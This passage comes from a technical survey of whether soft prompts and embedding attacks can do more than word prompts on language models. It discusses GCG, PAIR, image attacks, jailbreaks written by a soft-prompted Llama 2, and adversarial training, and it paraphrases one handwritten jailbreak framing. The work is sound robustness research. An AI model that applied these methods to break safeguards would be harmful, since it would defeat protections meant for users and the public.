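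Yu and colleagues state this for prompts of polynomial length, but their proof also rules out longer ones. It therefore shows that no word prompt can do this task, although the task is unusual. It doesn't establish claim (b) for either answer separately, because an attacker who can use a different prompt for each question may be able to quote each answer.

The argument gives little reason to see this as a difference between word prompts and soft prompts, although Yu and colleagues present it as one. As y grows, the question receives a shrinking share of the model's attention, whatever comes before it. In a model that normalises its vectors before attention, even a very large soft-prompt vector can't prevent this. The same argument should therefore rule out soft prompts on this task in most current models. The memorisation theorems for soft prompts don't contradict it, because they concern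 a finite dataset chosen in advance, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge is quite a different setting.

Two further theorems concern the length of the prompt. If the prompt grows more slowly than the answer (for instance, as the square root of the answer's length), its effect on the average loss per token disappears as the answer gets longer. The prompt may strongly affect the beginning of the answer, but later tokens depend mostly on the text already written. Yu and colleagues conclude that short prompts help little with long tasks.

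Short prompts could still break refusals. Suppose a harmful answer is 1,000 tokens long, and refusal training has reduced the probability of each of the first five tokens to e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. After those five tokens, the model is likely to continue the answer. A short prompt that makes them nearly certain lowers the average loss by only 0.025 per token, but it makes the whole answer about 70 billion times more likely, which is the change that matters to an attacker.

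If the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives almost the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. If a task has N such questions, all with different answers, the loss can't fall much below ln N, the loss from picking one of the N answers at random.

The theorem doesn't specify the constants that determine how long is "long enough", and for a real model they could be enormous. If one word's score is 10 higher than the others', it gets as much attention weight as 22,000 of them combined. With a difference of 20, it gets as much as nearly 500 million. A model may therefore find a question in a very long prompt without contradicting the theorem. Li and Liang saw performance rise with the length of a trained prefix and then fall slightly, after about 200 vectors for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text.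 But overfitting explains the fall at least as well as the longer prefix reducing the question's influence does.

Yu and colleagues also prove how many examples are needed to guarantee that a prompt's success on them carries over to new ones. The number must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. It is large because the guarantee covers every prompt up to a given length at once, including one that an optimiser picked because it did well on those examples. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, limiting the gap between success on the examples and success on new ones to ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 176,000 examples. By a standard statistical bound, testing one finished prompt on held-out questions takes fewer than 200 for the same margin, so held-out tests are far more practical for universal attacks.

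### Prompts as programs and as evidence

Two other results suggest that word prompts are very powerful. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that prompting is Turing-complete. They construct a single transformer of fixed size such that, for every computable function, some word prompt makes it compute that function on any input. The prompt acts as a program, which the transformer runs by writing out as many intermediate steps as it needs.

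Qiu and colleagues first choose a transformer for this purpose and then a prompt for each function, so they don't prove that a trained language model can run arbitrary programs. Yu and colleagues note that the transformer is a special construction, similar to one that Pérez and colleagues published in 2021. In that earlier design, attention can select one exact position however long the text becomes, so the question doesn't lose influence as the text grows, as it does in the transformers that Yu and colleagues study.

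Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if a model has any non-zero probability of an unwanted behaviour, a long enough prompt can bring it out. They treat the model as a mixture of two components, one of which behaves badly and has a small initial weight α. The prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also take this Bayesian view of prompting in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*.

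Suppose each sentence of the prompt is e^β times more likely under the bad component than under the good one. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

To bring its weight to 1 − ε, the prompt needs roughly (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε)) / β sentences. If α is one in a million, β = 1 and the target is 99%, the prompt needs 19 sentences. Safety training that makes α a thousand times smaller adds only about seven more. On these assumptions, claim (b) is false in practice for the behaviour, although the result concerns probabilities rather than greedy output.

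The weak point is the assumption about the components. A non-zero probability of bad behaviour isn't enough by itself, since nearly every string has a non-zero probability. Some text must also reliably shift the model towards the bad component, and safety training might prevent this without reducing the probability of bad behaviour to zero. The argument is more convincing for a general tendency, such as insulting the user, than for a particular forgotten fact, because if the weights no longer contain the fact, there is no component with that fact for a prompt to shift the model towards.

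The table sets out what each theorem takes as given.

| Result | Model | Prompt | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Haghtalab | Any weights, with normalisation and residual connections | One free vector per output vector | Every sequence of output vectors is possible |
| *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* | Single layer, under some conditions | One soft prompt of any length for two examples | Some pairs of examples are impossible |
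| Hu, Wang and colleagues | Suited to the task | One soft prompt for a finite dataset | The model can memorise the dataset |
| Yu and colleagues | Any weights, ordinary attention | One word prompt for two questions | Some pairs of long answers are impossible |
| Qiu and colleagues | Specially constructed | One word prompt per function | Every computable function is possible |
| Wolf and colleagues | Mixture with a recognisable bad component | A long enough word prompt | The bad behaviour becomes likely |

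Of the results so far, only the counting argument compares word prompts and soft prompts of the same length on the same trained model, and it does so only for targets like random strings.

In the mixture model, Yu and colleagues' theorem about short prompts is compatible with the argument of Wolf and colleagues, although the two seem hardest to reconcile because 19 sentences are very short compared with a book-length answer. A long bad text is evidence for the bad component, so even without a prompt, its total loss is at most ln(1/α) higher than under the bad component alone, or about 14 when α is one in a million. Shifting the weight to the bad component in advance therefore reduces the total loss by at most that fixed amount. Spread over 100,000 tokens, the reduction is negligible, as the theorem requires, but the shift still determines whether the model starts writing the text.

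## Small networks whose best possible prompt is known

The counting argument covers random strings, but for most other targets the only way to show that no word prompt of a given length works is to try them all. This is easy when the vocabulary has only two tokens. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained small networks to predict coin flips, tried every six-token word prompt, and compared the best one with soft prompts of the same length. The ideal predictions can be calculated from a formula, so they could also measure how far each prompt fell short of the ideal.

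### A prior over coins

Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks to predict coin flips. One was a one-layer transformer and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. For each training sequence, they drew a coin's probability of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1 and flipped the coin 100 times. The networks had to predict each flip from the ones before it, without being given θ.

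The best possible predictor for this data follows Bayes' rule. It starts with all values of θ equally plausible. After k heads in n flips, the plausibility of each θ is proportional to

θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This is 1/2 before any flips and 2/8 after one head and five tails. Training pushes a network towards these predictions because any others give a higher average loss.

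A word prompt for such a network is a made-up run of flips placed before the real ones, and it works as evidence about the coin. A prompt of one head and five tails lowers the predicted chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.25 before the first real flip. Wolf and colleagues used the same idea in their argument about bad behaviour but had to assume what the model's components were, whereas here the prior is known because the experimenters chose it.

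### Why one coin is within reach and two are not

Genewein and colleagues set two main targets for the trained networks. In one, every sequence comes from a coin with θ = 0.2. In the other, each sequence comes from either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin, with equal probability. They measured regret, the extra prediction loss compared with a predictor that knows which coin is in use.

A prompt can adapt the network to the single coin because the training range included similar coins. As a prompt with 20% heads gets longer, the plausible values of θ narrow around 0.2 and the regret approaches zero.

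Matching the two-coin target requires a belief with peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 and nothing in between. If a prompt has k heads in n flips, the log of the plausibility of a coin that lands heads with probability θ is k ln θ + (n − k) ln(1 − θ). This function curves downwards everywhere, so it has at most one peak. A prompt of mostly tails makes the 0.8 coin implausible, and one of mostly heads makes the 0.2 coin implausible. An even mixture puts the peak at 0.5, which matches neither coin.

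The formula also gives the size of the gaps for an ideal predictor. For sequences of 50 flips, the length used to tune the prompts, the predictor without a prompt assigns equal probability to every number of heads from 0 to 50. Its regret is therefore log₂ 51 minus the entropy of the true number of heads, or 5.67 − 3.54 = 2.13 bits. The table gives this and the other calculated values, in bits.

| Predictor | One coin (0.2) | Two coins (0.2 or 0.8) |
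|---|---|---|
| Trained on all coins, no prompt | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Trained on all coins, best six-token word prompt | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Ideal for the target | 0 | 1.0 |

For the single coin, the best six-token prompt has one head and five tails. The regret would fall to about 0.3 bits with the best 25-token prompt and 0.05 with 100 tokens. For two coins, the best six-token prompt has three heads and three tails, and it is worse than no prompt at all. (The ideal two-coin predictor still has a regret of one bit because it has to work out which coin it is seeing.)

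Longer word prompts don't help with the two coins either. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) searched prompts of up to 100 tokens for the ideal predictor, with sequences of 100 flips, and the best was the empty prompt. Their paper, *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, is a companion study from the same group. A balanced prompt did help when the two coins were closer together, because a single peak at 0.5 is a better compromise when both coins are near 0.5. The prompt was three heads and three tails for coins of 1/3 and 2/3, and eleven of each for coins of 2/5 and 3/5.

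This limit depends on the prior. If training had used only coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both equally plausible, and the two peaks would remain. Genewein and colleagues also construct an artificial predictor that treats its prompt as a program for computing the desired mixture, so a word prompt can make it produce any mixture of coins.

### Trying all 64 word prompts

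A six-token prompt of heads and tails can take 2⁶ = 64 forms, and Genewein and colleagues tried all of them. They compared the best with three kinds of six-position soft prefix, which they tuned by gradient descent. The network stores heads and tails as the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which an embedding matrix turns into vectors of 128 numbers. The soft prefixes differed in how far they could depart from this:

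- a simplex prefix mixes heads and tails in fixed proportions at each position, such as 30% and 70%;
- a real prefix uses any pair of numbers in place of (1, 0) or (0, 1);
- soft prompting, the method of Lester and colleagues, sets all 128 numbers directly.

Each tuning run used 1,000 steps with 256 sequences per step. Every run was repeated ten times, and the results were tested on 2,048 new sequences of 200 flips.

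For the single coin, soft prompting brought both the transformer and the LSTM to optimal predictions, and the predictions stayed nearly as good up to 200 flips, four times the tuning length. The other methods, which were the best word prompt and the simplex and real prefixes, did not reach optimal predictions.

Claim (a) is therefore true at length six if the behaviour is predicting the 0.2 coin optimally. The calculation in the table is for an ideal predictor, which the networks only approximate. Wenliang and colleagues point out that a trained network can accidentally do better than the ideal predictor on a particular target. Theory alone therefore couldn't rule out that some six-token prompt would work, but trying all 64 did. Claim (b) is false here for any reasonable tolerance, at least in the ideal case, because a longer run of flips gets as close to the optimum as needed.

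The ideal predictor uses only the number of heads in the prompt, so the 64 word prompts can put it into just seven states. None of the seven gives exactly 0.2, and in all of them a few unusual flips will still change the prediction a lot. A soft prompt has 6 × 128 = 768 adjustable numbers. In the trained networks, one main direction of the internal state tracks how many flips have gone by, and another tracks the ratio of heads to tails, so a soft prompt could perhaps imitate a very long run of flips with exactly the right ratio. That would explain at most part of soft prompting's advantage, because the soft prompts also put the networks into states unlike those that real flips produce. The later predictions remained stable even in those states.

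The failure of the simplex and real prefixes is weaker evidence than the failure of the word prompts, since gradient descent may have missed better prefixes. Genewein and colleagues suggest that soft prompting may have done better because the embeddings in these networks have far more dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, 128 against two. In large models such as Llama 2, the vocabulary has more tokens than the embeddings have dimensions, so some weighted combination of tokens can presumably produce any vector, and there would then be no difference between a real prefix and soft prompting.

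The experiment shows that soft prompts can do more than word prompts of the same length, but the gap is in the predicted probabilities and may not show in the text a user sees. Under greedy decoding, an ideal predictor would print tails forever with either the best word prompt or a perfect soft prompt.

No prefix of any kind reached the optimum for the two coins. Soft prompting improved on the untuned networks, but lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors helped only marginally. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum on both networks. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, also reached it on the transformer.

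The evidence about the two coins is weaker for soft prompts than for word prompts. For word prompts, there is a proof about the ideal predictor and an exhaustive search of prompts of length six on the real networks. For soft prompts, there are only repeated runs of gradient descent, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian theory doesn't strictly cover inputs that match no token. The claim that no soft prompt can produce the two-coin behaviour is of type (c), like the claim about word prompts that the failure of GCG supports.

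### Soft prompts on untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues then repeated the tuning on networks with random weights. These have no prior over coins, so a prompt can't work by supplying evidence about a coin. Soft prompting still brought the untrained transformer close to the optimum, both on the two-coin target and on the original training task, in which the coin can have any bias and the ideal predictor follows the (k + 1) / (n + 2) rule. The other prefixes had little effect.

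Performance broke down quickly after 50 flips, the length used in tuning, whereas the trained networks' performance had held up to 200 flips. A longer soft prompt made little difference. Soft prompting had almost no effect on the untrained LSTM, although the loss was still falling slowly when tuning ended.

It is unclear why the transformer is so much easier to steer. A plausible reason is that attention can average over all past flips, and that average is nearly the prediction this task requires. The soft prompt would then only have to push the random layers into a range where the average reaches the output. The LSTM has to keep a running count in its memory, which random weights are unlikely to do well.

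The tuning was itself a form of training, with 768 adjustable numbers and 256,000 example sequences. The ability to predict coins came from the examples, through the soft prompt. Wang and Lin similarly report that transformers with random weights memorised finite datasets when given a tuned prompt. The coin prompt supplied a general rule that worked on new sequences, whereas the prompts Chen and colleagues used to force unseen answers out of models supplied a particular text. For an auditor testing a skill on held-out cases, the same tuning on a randomly initialised copy would be a useful control, though a weak one, because a soft prompt can draw on much more in a trained model.

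### Optimal prompts that look wrong

Exhaustive search also shows that many of the best word prompts don't resemble the behaviour they produce. Wenliang and colleagues took a predictor trained on just two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.7, and searched for the best prompt for the 0.7 coin. They found that it was all heads, rather than the run with 70% heads that one might expect.

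This is because the prompt only has to tell the two coins apart. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Seven heads and three tails give odds of about 340 to 1, whereas ten heads give about 276,000 to 1. Someone who knew the target but not the training data would have no reason to try ten heads.

They found the same thing in a more complicated task, a game with two slot machines. They trained networks on the play of agents with different levels of skill, then tried all 65,536 possible 16-symbol prompts to see which led to the highest winnings. Prompting the network with eight moves by the most skilled agent led to lower winnings than the best prompts did, and lower than a handwritten prompt that never explored. The best prompts led to the same winnings as expert demonstrations four times as long. If good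 prompts can be this unintuitive with only two symbols, the failure of sensible handwritten prompts is weak evidence about what a larger model can do.

A search limited to short prompts can also miss the best one. For a 0.6 coin, which the two-coin predictor was not trained on, the best prompt sometimes stayed short as the permitted length grew, then jumped to a much longer one. Wenliang and colleagues suspect that earlier findings in favour of short prompts partly reflect poor searches at longer lengths. The same caution applies to claim (b), because a good prompt could exist at 60 tokens even if a search finds nothing at 20 and little improvement at 40.

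Even an exhaustive search can choose the wrong prompt if it scores the candidates on too few examples, since many have almost the same loss. This possible error makes the winning prompt hard to interpret, but it barely affects the comparison with soft prompts, because the chosen prompt performs almost as well as the best one.

### From coins to language models

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10²⁷ possible six-token prompts, which is too many to test, so nobody can repeat the main experiment on such a model. Wenliang and colleagues tried a partial version by fine-tuning GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on film reviews. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many prompts meant to lead to positive or negative reviews, then measured how well the models predicted real reviews after each prompt. With 250 reviews, the search rarely identified the best prompt, and it needed about 1,700 reviews to identify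 it half of the time. The best prompts tended to be very short, and their tone didn't always match that of the reviews. These results resemble the coin results, but "best" here means best among the prompts that Gemini wrote.

How far language models follow the Bayesian account is also uncertain. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested this with written coin flips on models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. All initially favoured heads. For models without instruction tuning, stating the coin's bias in words barely changed the predictions, which mostly stayed between 60% and 80% heads. Listing actual flips worked much better. Three flips clearly improved the predictions, although a hundred still didn't bring Llama 3.1 all the way to the right probabilities.

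The updates were roughly Bayesian, except that the models gave less weight to older flips. Gupta and colleagues describe this with a factor γ, which multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence after each new flip. An ideal predictor for a coin whose bias doesn't change has γ = 1. They estimated 0.88 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, and between 0.31 and 0.91 for the other models.

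This discounting undermines the argument that a longer word prompt can always get closer to a single coin. With a factor of γ, the total weight of the evidence can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ) flips, which is about eight for Llama 3.1 and two for the instruction-tuned version. However many flips the prompt contains, the model would stay about as unsure of the coin as if it had seen only eight or two, and the next few real flips would sway it. Claim (b) might then be true of prompts made only of flips. The estimates may exaggerate the effect, because the coin in this test switched from 75% to 25% heads halfway through, and discounting old evidence is sensible when the coin can change.

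A language model also accepts prompts that the small networks can't. Their vocabulary is only heads and tails, so a prompt can specify a target only by giving examples of it. Someone using a chat model can write "the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time", and if the training text contained enough such problems, the sentence may produce the two-peaked belief that no run of flips could. So the two-coin result doesn't identify any behaviour that word prompts can't produce in a large model. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell which tasks count as substantially new for a model whose training data is known only indirectly.

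Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, had several open models complete logic exercises after three worked examples. Adding the keyword "XOR", the name of the operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ, raised accuracy substantially, and by more than a full description of the rule did. The keyword for the opposite operation, "XNOR", which is about 15 times rarer in recent text, gave no improvement. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a word is useful evidence only if the training data connected it with the task.

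Berthon and colleagues also trained soft tokens to act as new vocabulary items for skills that frozen models lacked. The tokens worked in combination with skills absent from their training examples, and separately trained tokens worked together. Such a token does something useful that perhaps no single existing word does. But they didn't compare each soft token with every word prompt of the same length, so the study can't establish claim (a).

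That comparison is feasible even on a large model if the prompts are very short. Llama 2 has only 32,000 one-token prompts, so one could test them all on a given request against one optimised vector, which would settle claim (a) at length one. The number of prompts rises to about a billion at two tokens.

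## Turning a continuous attack back into words

Nobody can try every 20-token prompt on a large model. When a soft prompt succeeds and every word prompt tried fails, either no word prompt of that length works or the search missed one. Researchers have found ways to check in particular cases, for example by testing a search on problems with a known solution. In the cases they checked, a working word prompt usually existed, partly because such checks can reveal a working prompt but can rarely rule one out.

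### Why vectors are easier to search

A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as a vector moves. For a small change Δ to an embedding e,

L(e + Δ) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · Δ

The approximation gets worse as Δ grows. An embedding attack avoids the problem by taking tiny steps (0.001 per entry in the experiments by Schwinn and colleagues) and computing a new gradient after each one. A search over words can't take tiny steps, because replacing a token moves the vector all the way to another row of the embedding table.

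Suppose an embedding is a single number x, the loss is (x − 0.4)², and the vocabulary has only two tokens, at 0 and 1. At token 0, the loss is 0.16 and the gradient is −0.8. An attacker who can use any number can move x gradually to 0.4, where the loss is zero. An attacker limited to tokens can only swap to the token at 1. The linear approximation predicts that this swap will lower the loss by 0.8, to −0.64, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The true loss at 1 is 0.36, so the swap raises the loss.

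GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. With the settings in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, it shortlists 256 per position, picks 512 single swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each and keeps the best. It can still get stuck, because two swaps that help only in combination each score badly on their own. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) points out that continuous methods can adjust all positions together.

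Testing so many candidates takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues counted 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes through the model for each word attack in an earlier training method, compared with ten forward and ten backward passes for a vector attack. These practical obstacles are separate from the proof that searching for a prompt is NP-complete in the worst case.

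### Rounding to the nearest token

The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with the nearest token. In the one-number example, the best value is 0.4 and the nearest token is 0, so rounding returns the attacker to the starting point. Schwinn and colleagues found that rounding didn't give an effective attack on real models. In the ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Batuhan Akar rounded soft prompts that made models answer in German. None of the rounded versions produced a German answer.

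Rounding at the end tests only one prompt made of words. A method called PEZ, which Akar describes but didn't test, makes rounding part of the optimisation. At each step it rounds the vectors to real tokens, computes the gradient at the rounded prompt and applies that gradient to the unrounded vectors. The optimisation is therefore at least guided by prompts that someone could type.

The starting point of a soft prompt can also be a word prompt. For the circuit-breaker models, Schwinn and colleagues started from a sentence telling the model that the user was studying toxic behaviour, so it should follow instructions accurately and not hesitate to give toxic answers. They had noticed that starting from one repeated character often made the model repeat it. The sentence is a simple handwritten jailbreak, so its success rate without optimisation would have been a useful comparison.

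### Jailbreaks written by the attacked model

Schwinn and colleagues also obtained word prompts from an attack without translating the vectors. They optimised a universal soft prompt for Llama 2 on half of the *HarmBench* requests. With this soft prompt in the input, they asked the model to help evaluate the robustness of language models by writing a jailbreak for a given request. The jailbreak was meant to make another model begin its reply with the target text. They collected 200 jailbreaks for each unseen request, one at each step of the optimisation.

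Schwinn and colleagues report a success rate of 43.6% for these jailbreaks. Without the soft prompt, Llama 2 generally declined to write any, and the rate was 0%. The jailbreaks are ordinary text, so claim (b), that no word prompt of practical length works, is false for the requests on which they succeeded. The rate is presumably cumulative, with a request counted as a success if any of the 200 jailbreaks worked, so classifier mistakes may have inflated it somewhat.

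The 0% only reflects Llama 2's refusal to write jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how well other writers would do. A fairer baseline would be 200 jailbreaks per request from a model without refusal training. PAIR, in which a second model writes the prompts, reached 7.5% on Llama 2, but it normally makes far fewer than 200 attempts per request.

The adaptive attack, which adds a suffix found by random search to a handwritten template, had already broken Llama 2 on every request, so working word prompts were known to exist. The new result is that a soft prompt can help find them automatically. The soft prompt's vectors stopped the model from refusing, and the model then wrote the jailbreaks using whatever it had learned about persuasion and role-play. Because the jailbreaks aren't translations of the soft prompt, the experiment doesn't show whether any short run of words has the same effect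 as the vectors. Claim (a), about prompts of the same length, therefore remains open.

### Testing a search on solvable problems

Shortly before GCG appeared, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two word attacks on Vicuna: ARCA, which swaps tokens one at a time, and GBDA, which optimises probabilities over tokens. The attacker could change 30 tokens of the user's message to try to make the model print a short toxic phrase. The best success rate was 8%, which again could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

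To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that were known to have a solution. They took a passage from Wikipedia, put many different token sequences in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2 printed next. After "Barack", for instance, the next token is almost always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model may print a closing bracket instead. They chose outputs that about one sequence in a million produced, then tested whether the attacks could find such a sequence.

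ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Each problem had many solutions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which make about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so a problem that one in a million of these sequences solves has about 2,500 solutions. The longer problems, which allowed up to 20 tokens, had vastly more.

The failures on Vicuna were therefore almost no evidence of robustness. But if a search solves 95% of problems that have known solutions of similar rarity, its failure on a new problem is informative. However, it is hard to know how rare a solution to the new problem would be, if it has any. Carlini and colleagues ran these tests only on GPT-2, because trying so many sequences on a larger model would have taken too much computation.

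### Images as a continuous input

Carlini and colleagues had far more success with models that also accept images. An image encoder turns each image into vectors of the kind the language model uses for tokens, so an image is a kind of soft prompt, limited to the vectors the encoder can produce. Starting from random pixels, gradient descent found an image that produced the toxic output within 500 steps in every trial, on all three systems they attacked.

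Two of the systems, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, use Vicuna as their language model. So on much the same model, the word attacks failed at least 92% of the time and the image attacks always succeeded. Carlini and colleagues based their conjecture about better text attacks on this contrast and on the failed test problems, and GCG soon confirmed the conjecture for Vicuna. But the reasoning isn't valid in general, because a single vector can force a model to output strings of random characters that no word prompt of the same length can produce.

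An attacker also doesn't need access to the embeddings to send an image, since many services accept pictures through their ordinary interface. Optimising the image still requires gradients, but these can come from other models. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) optimised a single image for many requests. It reached success rates of up to 93% on some models and beat universal word prompts. Images optimised on several models at once also worked on models with other designs. Soft prompts seemingly don't transfer like this, perhaps because each model has its own embedding space, whereas every image model accepts the same pixels.

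### How the search for words has improved

The algorithms tested in 2023 are now obsolete. GCG got Vicuna to comply with most *HarmBench* requests, although that test had a different goal from the one ARCA and GBDA failed. Later methods reuse the results of earlier searches. AmpleGCG, for example, trains a language model to write adversarial suffixes, so an attacker can produce hundreds without running a new search for each request.

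Another approach replaces the search with a guess about what text would normally come before a harmful reply. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily work backwards from a reply to a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so an attacker can give it the harmful reply and have it fill in the prompt. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) took prompts this method had found for Llama 3 and tried them on five other models, including a circuit-breaker model. The prompts worked much more often than GCG's suffixes did.

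Hu and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing prompts that exploit an accident of one model from prompts that would lead to a harmful reply in natural text, and therefore in most models trained on it. A gradient search tends to find the first kind. It may miss a readable prompt that needs many coordinated changes to reach, even if that prompt would work on several models. This helps to explain why a failed search is such weak evidence that no working prompt exists.

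### Twenty tokens that produce German

Akar's thesis provides an unusually good test of whether failures come from the limits of words or from the search, because several searches covered the same set of possible prompts. Each search added a 20-token suffix to the same 30 English questions. Akar first built a steering vector, the average difference between a model's internal states on German text and on the same text in English. He then looked for suffixes that would produce the same internal state just before the reply begins as adding this vector does. A number called the strength sets how much of the vector to add.

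The table shows the percentage of questions that the models answered in German, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*.

| Suffix | What the search aimed for | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 soft tokens | Steered state, strength 1 | 96.67 | 93.33 |
| 20 soft tokens | Steered state, strength 2 | 93.33 | 70.00 |
| 20 word tokens | Steered state, strength 1 | 53.33 | 80.00 |
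| 20 word tokens | Steered state, strength 2 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| 20 word tokens | A fixed German opening | 36.7 | 83.3 |

Akar blames the discrete search for the word suffixes' lower scores at strength 1, and the other rows make it possible to test this. Whether a suffix makes Gemma answer in German doesn't depend on how it was found. The search at strength 2 found working suffixes for 26 of the 30 questions, so at least 10 of the 14 questions on which the search at strength 1 failed had a working suffix of the same length. By the same reasoning, so did at least 15 of the 19 questions on which the search that aimed for a fixed German opening failed.

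Claim (a) is therefore false for most of these questions, and Akar is right that working words existed and the search missed them. But the searches in the last three rows used the same algorithm for the same 250 steps, and the improvement came from changing the target. A poor choice of target was therefore at least as important as the difficulty of swapping tokens.

The results at strength 2 on Qwen support this. The word suffixes produced German on 29 questions and the soft suffixes on only 21, although the soft optimiser could have chosen any of the word suffixes. Akar suggests that the soft suffixes pushed the model into a state too extreme for it to write anything. The word suffixes probably did better because they couldn't push the model as close to that state. A soft prompt is an upper bound on how well words can meet the optimiser's objective, but not on how well they can produce the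 behaviour.

Jumping to a distant prompt during the search also helped. Akar trained one suffix made of words on 20 questions and tested it on 30 others, where it produced German on 22. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix partway through the search as fluent text of the same length, and the search continued from there. The resulting suffix worked on 29 of the 30 test questions, which matched the best result Akar got by optimising a separate soft suffix for each question. The final loss was about the same with and without the rewrite, so it did not reflect the improvement.

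Akar tested only word suffixes on refusals, which are a harder target than German. Doubling the search from 250 to 500 steps raised the number of jailbreaks from 9 of 22 requests to 12 on Qwen, and from 6 to 7 on Gemma. Some requests that failed at 250 steps therefore did have a working 20-token suffix that the search had not yet found. The experiment does not show how many of the remaining requests have one.

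### Predicting word attacks from vector attacks

If embedding attacks and word attacks exploit the same weaknesses, a fast embedding attack could indicate how a model would fare against slow word attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested this on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. They ran six word attacks, which together tried 727 prompts per request, and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. The word attacks took about 29 minutes of computing per request, while the embedding attack took five seconds.

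The embedding attack predicted the results of the word attacks fairly well. Across model families, its rank correlation with them was apparently 0.90, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Sending the plain request gave a higher correlation, 0.94. But the plain request succeeded less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models, so it predicted the actual success rates poorly, and the embedding attack predicted them better. The embedding attack also ranked the models better when there were fewer than 50 requests to test.

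A correlation across models doesn't show that every request broken by a soft prompt also has a working word prompt. Suppose an embedding attack breaks 80% of requests on one model and 40% on another, while word attacks break 40% and 20%. The correlation would be perfect, but at least half of the requests broken by the embedding attack would have no known word prompt. The success of the plain request also suggests a simpler explanation for the correlation. Some models may be more reluctant to comply than others, and every attack's success rate partly reflects this. Many of the 33 models are versions of Llama 3 8B, so they provide less independent evidence than 33 unrelated models would.

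An attack that always succeeds can't be used to rank models. This would have ruled out the embedding attack that, under its cumulative scoring, scored 100% on every model in 2024.

Xhonneux and colleagues report an even higher correlation, 0.99, between a model's loss under vector attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with the same method. The result is encouraging for that method but is weak evidence about models in general.

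### Training against vectors to stop words

A more demanding test is whether training a model to resist vector attacks also protects it from word attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues altered the embeddings of harmful requests to make a harmful reply more likely, then trained the model to answer the altered input with "Sorry, I can't do that". They let each embedding move by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. A region that small almost certainly contains no other token's embedding, so any protection against other word prompts has to come from generalisation.

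Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five models against vector attacks, which considerably reduced the average success of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Gemma gained no robustness when they fine-tuned it in the same way without the vector attacks, so the attacks were responsible for the improvement. However, PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. In informal conversations with the trained models, the researchers also found that the models refused some requests phrased as commands but answered the same requests when they began with "Could you please".

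*MixAT* (2025) tested the method against more word attacks. On Llama 3, vector training cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70.0%. At least one attack worked on 82.5% of requests. On a released Zephyr model trained with the method, PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time, although Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 10%. The two tests may have differed in how extensively they ran PAIR, which is the usual problem with claims that no search has found a prompt.

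*MixAT* also compared vector training with training on requests reworded by PAP, an attack that applies a fixed set of persuasion strategies. A mixed method applied vector attacks to both the reworded and the original requests. The table shows success rates against Zephyr, in percent.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
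| Vector attacks only | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Rewordings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Vector attacks and rewordings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

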